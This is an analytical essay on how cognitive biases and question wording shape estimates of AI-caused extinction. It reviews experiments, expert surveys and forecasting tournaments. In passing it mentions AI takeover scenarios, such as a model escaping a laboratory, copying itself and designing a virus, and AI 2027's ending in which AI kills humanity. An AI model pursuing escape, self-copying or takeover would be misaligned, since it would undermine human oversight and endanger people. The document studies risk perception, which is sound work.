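The professional analysts who judged a break in US–Soviet relations made a larger error. They put the probability of a break at 0.14%, but the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a break at 0.47%. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally ask how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and that this higher probability raises their estimate of the cause and effect together.

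More charitably, the earthquake may have reminded some students of a danger that the others had overlooked, since each person saw only one version of the question. In that case, the students who read the detailed version learned something from it, and their higher estimate was the better one.

Other experiments rule this explanation out by showing both statements to the same people. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man chosen at random for a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second cannot be more likely than the first, but 58% chose it. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two different men, the share making the error fell to 29%. Much of the effect therefore came from the apparent link between age and heart attacks.

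People can easily make this mistake about an AI catastrophe. "AI causes human extinction this century" may seem less likely than a story in which a model escapes from a laboratory, copies itself around the world and designs a virus that kills everyone. Yudkowsky warned about this mistake in *Conjunction Fallacy*, where he invites readers to count the details in their favourite futurist's predictions.

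Tversky and Kahneman also expected people to overestimate the chance that a plan will succeed when it depends on a series of likely steps. A plan with ten independent steps, each 90% likely to work, has only about a 35% chance of success. This error could lead people to overestimate the probability that a misaligned AI carries out an elaborate plot. It could equally lead them to overestimate the probability that a company's elaborate safety plan works, and so to underestimate the risk of disaster.

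### Listing the ways an event can happen

Support theory covers a related effect. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. When people judge the probability of A as opposed to B, their answer is

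s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)],

where s(A) and s(B) are the support for each. Listing specific ways in which A could happen generally increases s(A), even if the original description already covered them all.

Suppose a woman's support for the hypothesis that AI will cause a catastrophe is 1 and her support for the hypothesis that it won't is 4, so she estimates the probability of a catastrophe at 20%. An article that describes several routes to catastrophe doubles the first number, and her estimate rises to 33%. If she then reads about several ways to prevent a catastrophe and the second number doubles too, her estimate returns to 20%.

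In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues found the effect among doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital physicians. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had the same choices plus three more named diagnoses, including appendicitis. The first group gave a 50% probability to everything other than gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy, while the second group gave the same possibilities 69%.

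The longer list may have helped doctors who had forgotten about appendicitis. Redelmeier and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which there was nothing to forget. They asked 52 expert physicians about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one outcome: that he would die in hospital, that he would leave but die within a year, that he would live between one and ten years, or that he would live longer. The averages were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. Each group gave too much weight to the outcome it was asked about and too little to the others.

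The problem disappeared when there were only two possibilities. One group of medical students put the man's chance of surviving his hospital stay at 78%, and another put his chance of dying in hospital at 21%. These estimates add up to 99%, so merely asking about an outcome did not inflate its estimated probability.

The two experiments with physicians correspond to two ways a list of AI dangers could raise someone's p(doom). The list could tell them about a route they had never considered, which is a good reason to revise an estimate. Or it could draw attention to routes they already knew about while the alternatives remained a vague "everything else". Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. A person who has read twenty pages on how AI could end in disaster should spend some time on how disaster could fail to happen, and an enthusiast should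 do the opposite. Splitting a risk into steps can also distort estimates, depending on how the steps are chosen.

### Headlines about AI catastrophe

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments from 2024 on the effect of news coverage. They had 10,800 participants in total, mostly in the United States and the rest in the United Kingdom. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all about existential threats from AI, all about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or all about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of The New York Times so that the three sets of headlines would differ only in content.

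People who read about existential threats rated AI as more capable of causing them. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was 0.31, but this was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

These ratings are a poor substitute for probabilities. For the capability question, participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem, and a person can believe that AI could destroy humanity without expecting it to. To address this, Hoes and Gilardi added separate questions about impact and likelihood within ten years. But in their main text they give no figure for how much the existential headlines changed the rated likelihood of existential outcomes. The experiments therefore show that alarming headlines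 make AI seem more dangerous, but not how much they would change anyone's p(doom).

The increase might also reflect learning. Someone who learns from a headline that prominent scientists fear human extinction has gained relevant evidence, though perhaps not very strong. Because the control group read nothing, the comparison combines the effects of new facts, alarming language and spending a minute on the subject. If another group read the same facts in dull prose, any difference from the headline readers would come from the presentation, and any difference from the control group would come mostly from the information.

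Hoes and Gilardi ran the experiments mainly to find out whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and they found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, the existential headlines seemed to lower the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten, but the third experiment didn't reproduce the drop. Making one AI risk more salient doesn't necessarily make others seem smaller. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as humanlike, points out that institutions could shift their funding and attention even if individuals' concerns don't change. It also suggests that humanlike descriptions make speculative AI agents easier to imagine, but says researchers still need to test whether such descriptions cause misplaced fears.

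### An audience before and after a talk

The Harvard survey bears more directly on how arguments change p(doom), because respondents gave probabilities. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is by Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Soares co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. On 11 March 2026, he summarised this argument for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

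About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the survey both before and after. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, counting each answer as the midpoint of its range, but this makes the change look larger than it was. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 people chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

| Previous familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
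|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Learning would produce roughly this pattern, because newcomers had the most to learn, while people who already knew the arguments had presumably taken them into account. But one-sided persuasion would produce it too, because newcomers are the least able to think of replies. The drop among experts is weak evidence, since it comes from two self-described experts.

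One detail suggests that the event persuaded newcomers, or at least that they overreacted to it. Before the event, people's estimates weren't significantly related to their familiarity with the subject. If the newcomers had only learned what the others already knew, they should have ended near the others' estimates, but they started at about the same level and ended higher. This isn't conclusive, because people reported their own familiarity, and those who had read a lot may have become too attached to their earlier numbers.

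Kestin and Soares also found that people became more confident, with the largest increase among those who knew little beforehand. They take this as a sign that the audience updated its beliefs. But a misleading speech can also make people more confident, so the increase doesn't help distinguish learning from distortion.

The survey had no control group, and anonymity could reduce but not eliminate the pressure to agree with the speaker. The most useful addition would be an equally capable speaker who thinks the risk is low. Organisers could randomly assign which speaker each person hears first. The two groups' estimates should differ after the first talk because they have heard different arguments. After both talks, everyone will have heard the same arguments, so any remaining difference would be due to the order. Asking again a month later would show whether the change lasted.

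### Stories about the reader's own life

Stories may have more influence when people help write them. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses a language model to help people write about how a policy problem would affect their own lives. The system collects details about a person's circumstances, generates an opening and suggests continuations as the person types. Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages fail partly because people can't relate them to themselves, and such a system might help them do so.

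The experiments were not about AI catastrophe, however. The first had 1,007 participants, and those using the system wrote about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. The second had 894 participants and was about a cyberattack on satellites. For comparison, some participants read a story by an expert, and others used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

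The results below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers normally vary. Closeness means how relevant and easy to imagine the problem felt.

| Effect of writing the personal story | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with the expert's story | +0.36 | +0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with the expert's story | +0.16 | +0.54 |
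| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | +0.10 (not significant) | +0.67 |

The problems felt closer by similar amounts in both experiments, but only the satellite story had much effect on policy support. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that more people already had firm opinions about science funding. If so, a vivid story about AI may sway newcomers but, as in the Harvard experiment, have little effect on people who have argued about p(doom) for years. Nobody in these experiments estimated a probability, so any such effect on p(doom) is a guess.

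About a third of the favourable comments on the satellite story came from people who had learned how much of daily life, including card payments, depends on satellites. But the system also made up details, such as a phone call to an aunt who had in fact died. The comparison groups can't fully separate the effect of the true information from that of the invented details. The expert's story about satellites also described how an attack would disrupt everyday life, but it didn't contain the same facts as the personal stories, and the people who wrote about an unrelated topic received no facts about satellites. A plain list of the facts in the personal stories would be a better comparison.

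Detail also made some people less convinced. The 14-month wait was among the most common reasons people gave for finding the first story effective, and also for finding it ineffective. In the second experiment, 29 of 78 substantive complaints were that the story was implausible, and one participant found it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". A vivid AI scenario could likewise lower the estimates of readers who reject one detail and dismiss the general danger with it.

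Imagination can improve judgment when it accompanies accurate information. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes work at Duke University in which participants imagined people they knew coming to harm, and older people responded especially well. The researchers could tell which judgments were better because infection rates give some idea of the actual risk, but no similar figure exists for AI takeover.

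### Detailed scenarios such as "AI 2027"

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed account of how AI might develop over the following years. A fictional company uses AI to speed up its own research and has vastly superhuman systems by around the end of 2027. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company slows down and a small group of people keeps control of its AI. In the other, the company races against a Chinese rival and the AI eventually kills humanity.

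The authors chose this form partly because asking repeatedly what would happen next helped them notice questions and connections that a more abstract forecast might miss. They also wanted to make concrete predictions and encourage critics to do the same, so that people could later see who had been right. Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario in 2021 that correctly anticipated American export controls on AI chips, among other things.

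Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome was feasible, but could be highly misleading as the main way to estimate its probability. Scenarios also benefit their writers more than their readers, who see one smooth sequence without the steps the writers struggled with or the alternatives they discarded. A scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that vivid stories make superintelligence easy to discuss, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

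Critics can also err by multiplying the probabilities of all the story's steps and concluding that there is little danger. The calculation shows only that this exact story is unlikely. Its authors can agree and still think an AI takeover likely, because it could happen in many other ways. The story's dates, which its authors have since revised, can also prove wrong without making a later takeover much less likely.

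The scenario has two endings, which partly follows the advice to describe the alternatives in equal detail. But both endings depend on superhuman AI arriving within a few years. A reader may form a balanced view of whether such an AI would kill everyone and still overestimate the chance that it arrives that soon, because the scenario has no equally vivid branch in which progress stalls.

Dates and probabilities in a scenario can also act as anchors, starting points from which people adjust too little. In an experiment described in *Anchoring and Adjustment*, the psychologist Scott Plous surveyed more than 2,000 people between 1985 and 1987 about the probability of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Before giving their own estimates, some said whether the probability was above or below 1%, and others whether it was above or below 90% or 99%. The low number lowered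 people's estimates and the high numbers raised them, apparently regardless of how concerned they were about nuclear war or how much they knew about it. Plous warns that discussing worst-case scenarios can unintentionally have the same effect.

A famous scenario can influence people who never see it. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before an American television film about nuclear war aired and again afterwards. The film and the controversy around it affected how likely people thought nuclear war was and how they felt about it. Many of the changes occurred across the whole sample, including people who hadn't watched. Comparing readers of *AI 2027* with everyone else could therefore underestimate its influence. Readers also probably differed from non-readers before they opened it.

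A randomised experiment would avoid these problems, but there doesn't seem to have been one on *AI 2027*. One group could read the scenario, another a plain summary of its evidence and arguments, a third an equally detailed story in which AI progress is slow and harmless, and a fourth nothing. Each person would then estimate the probability of human extinction from AI by any route, and of extinction in the way the scenario describes. If the summary raised estimates as much as the full scenario did, the arguments would explain the change. If readers of the scenario thought extinction in the way it describes was more likely than extinction by any route, they would have committed the conjunction fallacy, which no evidence in the scenario could justify.

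## How the wording and format of a question change the answer

*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts spent several months in 2022 estimating the chances of human extinction and other catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, also surveyed 912 college graduates about these risks. The format of the question changed the graduates' answers so much that it surprised the institute's staff.

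### Two per cent or 1 in 30 million

The graduates first answered in percentages. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from all causes and 2% from AI alone. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute showed them ten events with known probabilities and then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The events included a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning (about 1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million from all causes and 1 in 30 million from AI.

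Since 2% is 1 in 50, the estimate for AI shrank by a factor of 600,000. The examples contained no information about AI, so at least one of the two answers must be badly distorted.

Asking for percentages may have pushed the earlier answers up. Most percentages people see in daily life lie between 1 and 99, so someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely but possible may settle on 1% or 2%. Format also affects how large a probability sounds, as 0.1% sounds small while 1 in 1,000 sounds alarming, although they are the same. On this view, people start with a rough feeling and choose whichever number seems to express it in the format they are given.

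Alternatively, the examples may have lowered the later answers. Someone who has just read about deaths from lightning may decide that human extinction must be rarer and write a number in the millions. This would be anchoring, as in Plous's surveys on nuclear war, where mentioning 1% or 99% beforehand shifted people's estimates.

The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its results can't show whether the format, the examples or both led people to give tiny numbers. An experiment with four groups could separate the two effects. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in the "1 in X" format, and one group of each pair would see the rare events first. If the examples are responsible, people who answer in percentages should also give tiny numbers after reading that lightning kills 0.0003% of people. If the format is responsible, people should give tiny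 numbers in the "1 in X" format without any examples.

When the graduates estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 in percentages, their median was 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, so the percentage format didn't prevent them from giving very small numbers. It may still have encouraged them to choose 1% or 2% for more distant dates. In the other format, half of them thought extinction from AI was at most a third as likely as a newborn becoming president. They may have ranked extinction below the rare events they had just read about without much idea how far below it belonged.

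The format hardly changed how respondents saw AI relative to other dangers. Their median estimate for AI was 40% of their median for all causes when they answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in the "1 in X" format. So people may have fairly stable opinions about which dangers are greater, even if their absolute probabilities are almost arbitrary.

The lower answer isn't obviously more sensible. Superforecasters in the tournament gave a median probability of about 1 in 23,000 for extinction from natural causes by 2100. Anyone who accepts both that figure and 1 in 30 million for AI must think natural causes are over 1,000 times more likely than AI to end humanity this century.

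Pollsters often offer phrases instead of numbers, but this hides the problem. In a 2023 YouGov poll whose question set no time limit, 44% of respondents thought it "somewhat" or "very" likely that AI would cause the end of the human race. When Rethink Priorities asked a different sample that year about the next ten years, 66% chose "not at all likely", the lowest option. Someone who puts the probability at 1% and someone who puts it at 1 in 30 million could both choose that option.

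### Whether experts would change their answers as much

The experts and superforecasters in the tournament answered in percentages. A member of the institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity, thought the format had probably affected them less than it affected the public. Most of the experts had already formed views on the subject, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The median superforecaster gave extinction from AI by 2030 a probability of 0.0001%, or 1 in a million, so answering in percentages can't have kept that group from giving small numbers.

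But a smaller effect could still be very large. The median estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Suppose the "1 in X" format reduced the experts' median by a factor of 10,000 and the superforecasters' by 1,000, both far less than the drop among graduates. The medians would fall to about 1 in 330,000 and 1 in 260,000. Many people who take the risk seriously because experts put it at a few per cent would then have to reconsider.

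Nobody seems to have published such a test on either group. It would also be hard to interpret if the experts' answers stayed the same. Someone who has told colleagues for years that their p(doom) is 10% can easily convert it to 1 in 10, but the original 10% may have come from thinking in percentages.

Estimates of very small probabilities are doubtful for a more general reason. Morris points out that people usually treat such probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. If so, simply asking about extinction could raise the estimate. The medical students who judged a heart patient's chances of survival didn't inflate the risk in this way, but that risk was much larger, about one in five. The institute planned to test whether top forecasters can tell 0.001% from 0.000001%. Stan Pinsent, replying to Morris, suspected that people who believe the smaller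 figure often say the larger one, and that the opposite mistake is much rarer.

The definition of extinction may have caused a similar error. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, noted that extinction in the tournament's questions meant a fall in the world's population to 5,000, a loss of 99.99994%. Grilo guessed that many forecasters were imagining losses of 99% to 99.99%, which would leave between 800,000 and 80 million people alive. Forecasters who did so would overestimate the probability of extinction even if their estimates for the smaller disaster were accurate.

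### Different wordings for AI researchers

The surveys of AI researchers show smaller effects. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a survey that included several questions about the worst outcomes and gave different versions to different researchers. The late-2023 results were as follows.

| What the researchers estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
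| The same outcome within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same outcome because humans cannot control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 9% |

Loss of control is only one route to extinction or disempowerment, yet the median answer to the question about it was twice the median answer to the general question. Naming a cause may have made the outcome seem more plausible, as mentioning an earthquake did for Tversky and Kahneman's students, or it may have reminded researchers of a danger they would otherwise have overlooked.

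Chance could also explain some of the difference. Researchers tend to choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small shift in their answers can double the median. The means differ by only about 3 points. But the 2022 survey produced the same two medians, which makes pure chance less likely.

For the question in the last row, researchers instead assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, then divide 100% among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad and extremely bad. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, a page on a prediction market, reproduces the wording. The mean answer was lower, even though researchers no longer had to allow for the possibility that such machines never arrive. Seeing the good outcomes listed may have led some researchers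 to give them more weight. That would fit support theory, in which describing the alternatives to an event reduces its estimated probability.

The late-2023 wave appears to be the newest with published results. Traders on Manifold have put the chance that the median answer to the five-part question will exceed 5% in the next wave at 69%. Because 5% is such a common answer, the median could rise above it without much change in what most researchers believe.

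### How the choice of categories can move an estimate

When people divide probability among several categories, they tend to start by giving each an equal share and then adjust too little. Psychologists call this partition dependence, because the answer depends on how the questioner has divided up the possibilities. Unlike the effect in support theory, it can occur even when the categories don't bring any new ideas to mind. People may already know what could happen and still judge an outcome more likely because it is listed separately.

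A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let b be the probability that a person would give an outcome on reflection, n the number of categories, and w the weight that the person places on an equal split. The stated probability is then

w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × b.

Suppose a woman would put the chance of catastrophe at 1% on reflection, but her answer gives a weight of 0.3 to an equal split across the categories offered. She will say 15.7% if the only choices are catastrophe and no catastrophe, 6.7% if catastrophe is one of five categories, and 3.7% if it is one of ten. The equal split raises her estimate because she thinks catastrophe is less likely than an equal share, and it would lower the estimate of someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain.

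The researchers' answers to the five-part question show that experts don't simply divide probability equally among the options, which would have put 20% on "extremely bad", four times the median answer of 5%. But the median could still be too high. In the model, a researcher whose actual estimate was 1% would answer 5% after giving the equal split a weight of only about 0.21.

### Twenty-four risks on a five-level scale

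*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test case. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, from toxic content to AI pursuing its own goals. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic.

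Assuming organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average chance of at least 10% of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030. AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest average, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, the risk closest to a takeover, averaged about 17%.

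An equal split across five levels gives 20% to each, so the highest estimates for catastrophe are very close to what the experts would have given without thinking about the question. With the levels numbered from 1 to 5, an equal split also gives an average severity of 3, or "substantial", and Saeri and colleagues report that the median scores cluster around that level. Even assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic precautions, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. A tendency to put a few points in every box would help explain why such different risks all have this much probability at the top of the scale.

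But the experts clearly did more than spread their points around. The five most severe risks had average severities of 3.44 to 3.49, well above 3, and the estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12% when experts assumed precautions. One expert on discrimination wrote that they gave 70% to substantial harm and 30% to severe harm, which left nothing for catastrophe. An average of 20% can also hide serious disagreement. If 80 people say 5% and 20 say 80%, the average is 20%, though nobody answered close to that. Saeri and colleagues found that experts did disagree sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

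A randomised test could show how much the scale contributed. One group of experts would receive the original five levels, and a second would receive a version with the lower four combined into one. A third would see the top level divided into several, such as 1 to 10 million deaths, 10 to 100 million, and over 100 million. The total probability of catastrophe should be the same in every group. If it increased with the number of catastrophic categories, partition dependence would be the likely cause.

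A risk can also look small because the rating scale has no category for the harm involved. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate risks to the welfare of possibly sentient AI, but none of the study's ten areas of harm covered harm to AI itself. They told the experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights, which the experts found difficult. The researchers left these ratings out of their main figures and warned readers not to take the low numbers as a judgment that the problem is unimportant. The low numbers mostly reflect the missing column, so they are a poor estimate of s-risk.

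The researchers also asked every expert to choose the three risks that concerned them most, which gave a different ranking. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came 8th of 24 on this measure but 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that salience may have influenced the choices. The comparison is imperfect because everyone could choose from the full list, while only experts in the relevant field rated each risk's severity.

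### Why another panel gave much lower numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in May and June 2026. The median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The Delphi estimate for dangerous capabilities alone is about 270 times the first figure and more than 20 times the second.

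| | Delphi study | Expert panel, Wave 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of catastrophe | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm in other areas | More than 10% of people die within five years |
| Period | Late 2025 to late 2030 | By 2030 |
| Condition | No additional measures against AI risks | Slow or rapid AI progress |
| Cause | One of 24 risks at a time | AI in general |
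| Summary of answers | Mean | Median |
| Result | 21.5% for the highest risk | 0.08% or 1% |

The definitions are the most obvious difference. Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, while the Delphi study's threshold for a catastrophe is one million deaths. An outcome in the Delphi study could also qualify without any deaths, for example through financial losses or a total surveillance state. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after pilot testing, because some AI risks may already cause more damage than that each year. They note that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% line.

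Even $100 billion may be a low bar if experts add up many separate losses, as some did in written comments that discuss annual costs across the whole economy. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert in Wave 9 expected them to reach $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 if AI progress is slow. At that rate, total reported losses would pass $100 billion before 2030, although AI would be responsible for only some of them. An expert could therefore reasonably give a 20% chance to a catastrophe of this kind and a tiny chance to the deaths of 800 million people.

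The panel's answers to another question suggest that the definition of the outcome matters a great deal. The experts who put the chance of an AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage at 62% by 2050 also gave a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. If the second figure is conditional on the event happening at some point, as their estimate for 2035 was, the overall chance by 2031 is about 16%. That is similar to the Delphi figures and at least 15 times the chance the same panel gave for the deadlier catastrophe by 2030. The comparison isn't exact, because 50 deaths is a much lower bar than a million, but it shows that a panel can give both very high and very low numbers when the outcomes are different enough.

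The panel's progress scenarios explain little of the gap. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. *Introducing LEAP* reports that in an early wave experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, leaving 49% for something in between. The overall chance of the deadlier catastrophe by 2030 would be about 0.3% if the middle scenario were as safe as the slow one, and about 0.7% if it were as dangerous as the rapid one. These calculations treat the panel as one person, but no weighted average of the estimates for the slow and rapid scenarios can exceed 1%.

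The Delphi scenarios concern precautions instead of progress. The researchers kept the descriptions short because they worried that details such as a percentage of GDP would act as anchors. Experts therefore had to imagine both the precautions and the AI systems for themselves. Each expert also rated both scenarios, and people who have just said how bad things will be without precautions may feel that they ought to give a lower number with them. This may partly explain why average severity was lower with precautions for all 24 risks.

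The samples differ too. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people through channels they could track, and 163 of them completed the survey. Other participants nominated themselves. Participants rated severity only in the fields where they claimed expertise, and people often choose a field because its dangers worry them. The researchers acknowledge that their experts may be more concerned than experts in general and less accurate than practised forecasters. But superforecasters on the other panel thought the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage slightly more likely than the experts did, so forecasting skill doesn't always lead to a lower estimate.

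The gap is wider still because one study reports means and the other reports medians. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean for extinction or disempowerment within 100 years was almost three times the median. If the Delphi answers were equally skewed, the median for dangerous capabilities would be around 7%. This figure is a guess, since skewness varies between questions.

People also interpret the phrase "caused by AI" differently. Some members of the expert panel thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine a disaster without it, while others saw dangers from other sources as largely separate from AI. A Delphi participant asked whether harm meant all the damage involving an AI system or only the damage beyond what would have happened without it. The participant's example was a statistical formula that overestimates some patients'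 kidney function, so they miss out on transplants and die. If those patients could not have afforded a better test, it's unclear how many of the deaths to blame on the formula.

The definitions alone could explain most of the gap, and using means and the choice of experts probably explain some of the rest. Partition dependence may have raised the Delphi figures, but the comparison is little evidence of this because the studies differ in so many other ways. The most useful next step would be to ask the Delphi experts the panel's question about 10% of humanity.

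The public can easily miss how a study defines "catastrophic". MIT's study website, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists as its first main finding that 18 of 24 risks "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes", but defines the term only further down. Readers who picture hundreds of millions of deaths will think the experts are far more alarmed than they are.

The 18 risk categories overlap, so combining their probabilities as if they were independent would be misleading. For example, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, so a single disaster could satisfy several estimates at once. If each risk had a 10% chance, assuming independence would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the experts to estimate an overall probability,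 and they warn against inferring a high one.

### What happened between the Delphi rounds

The experts answered in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 completed all three rounds. After the first round, they could see the distribution of the group's answers and read one another's anonymous explanations. Saeri and colleagues have published the data, but their main results are the final estimates and don't show how far the severity estimates moved between rounds.

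Those movements could help show whether the format distorted the answers. If experts had at first spread their points evenly because the question was unfamiliar, their answers should have become less even as they gave it more thought. A general shift towards the group average would be harder to interpret, because experts might have learned from good arguments or simply anchored on the average. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with prominent colleagues, but experts can still see the average.

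The procedure could also have discouraged experts from changing their answers. In later rounds, the survey form already contained each expert's earlier responses, so keeping them took less effort than changing them. The experts also saw AI-generated summaries above the individual comments. One summary, on AI pursuing its own goals, began with the concerned experts' predictions of substantial to severe harm and ended with the views of those who found the risk implausible. Showing half of the experts the same summary in reverse order would test whether the order affected their revisions.

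## What forecasting tournaments show about the gap between groups

The experts in the Delphi study could read one another's reasons, but they had nothing to gain by persuading anyone. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute offered prizes for good arguments and put people who disagreed on the same teams. If experts and superforecasters differed only because each group lacked information the other had, four months of discussion should have brought their estimates together.

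### How the tournament worked

The economist Ezra Karger planned the tournament with Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research had identified the superforecasters. Many people quoted the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of several existential risks from *The Precipice*, although they were one man's opinion. In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger recalls that he and Tetlock could not find a systematic survey of such estimates. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit short-run events with verifiable outcomes, and that a tournament on existential risk would also have to reward people for spotting early warning signs and explaining them well.

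The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts. (Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, reverses these two numbers, but the post's table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.) The experts came from several fields, and only about 30 were AI experts.

Participants went through four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
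2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and they could revise their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to discuss the questions together.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again.

Every participant estimated the chances of extinction and of a lesser catastrophe from AI, nuclear war and other sources by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions, including some about AI progress. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so on questions beyond 2030 they rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. The tournament produced more than five million words of argument.

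### The size of the gap

The table shows the final median estimates for AI. Extinction meant that the human population fell below 5,000, and catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years.

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
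| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

Experts gave higher figures for nuclear war too, but both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004% by 2100. Karger takes this as a sign that experts don't simply exaggerate every small probability. The comparison slightly favors the experts, because anyone can look up how often large asteroids hit the Earth, which leaves less room for feelings or habits of mind to affect the estimates.

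The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people who gave higher probabilities for AI risks also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. A general dread of disaster would produce this pattern, but so would a considered belief that societies are fragile and governments respond badly to new threats. One commenter on the announcement suggested giving participants a personality test, expecting those most concerned about AI to score higher on neuroticism, but there is no sign that the organisers gave one.

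When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, so the superforecasters were not simply dismissing the risk. People who kept their estimates low because they couldn't bear to think about the subject would probably not have given it the most money.

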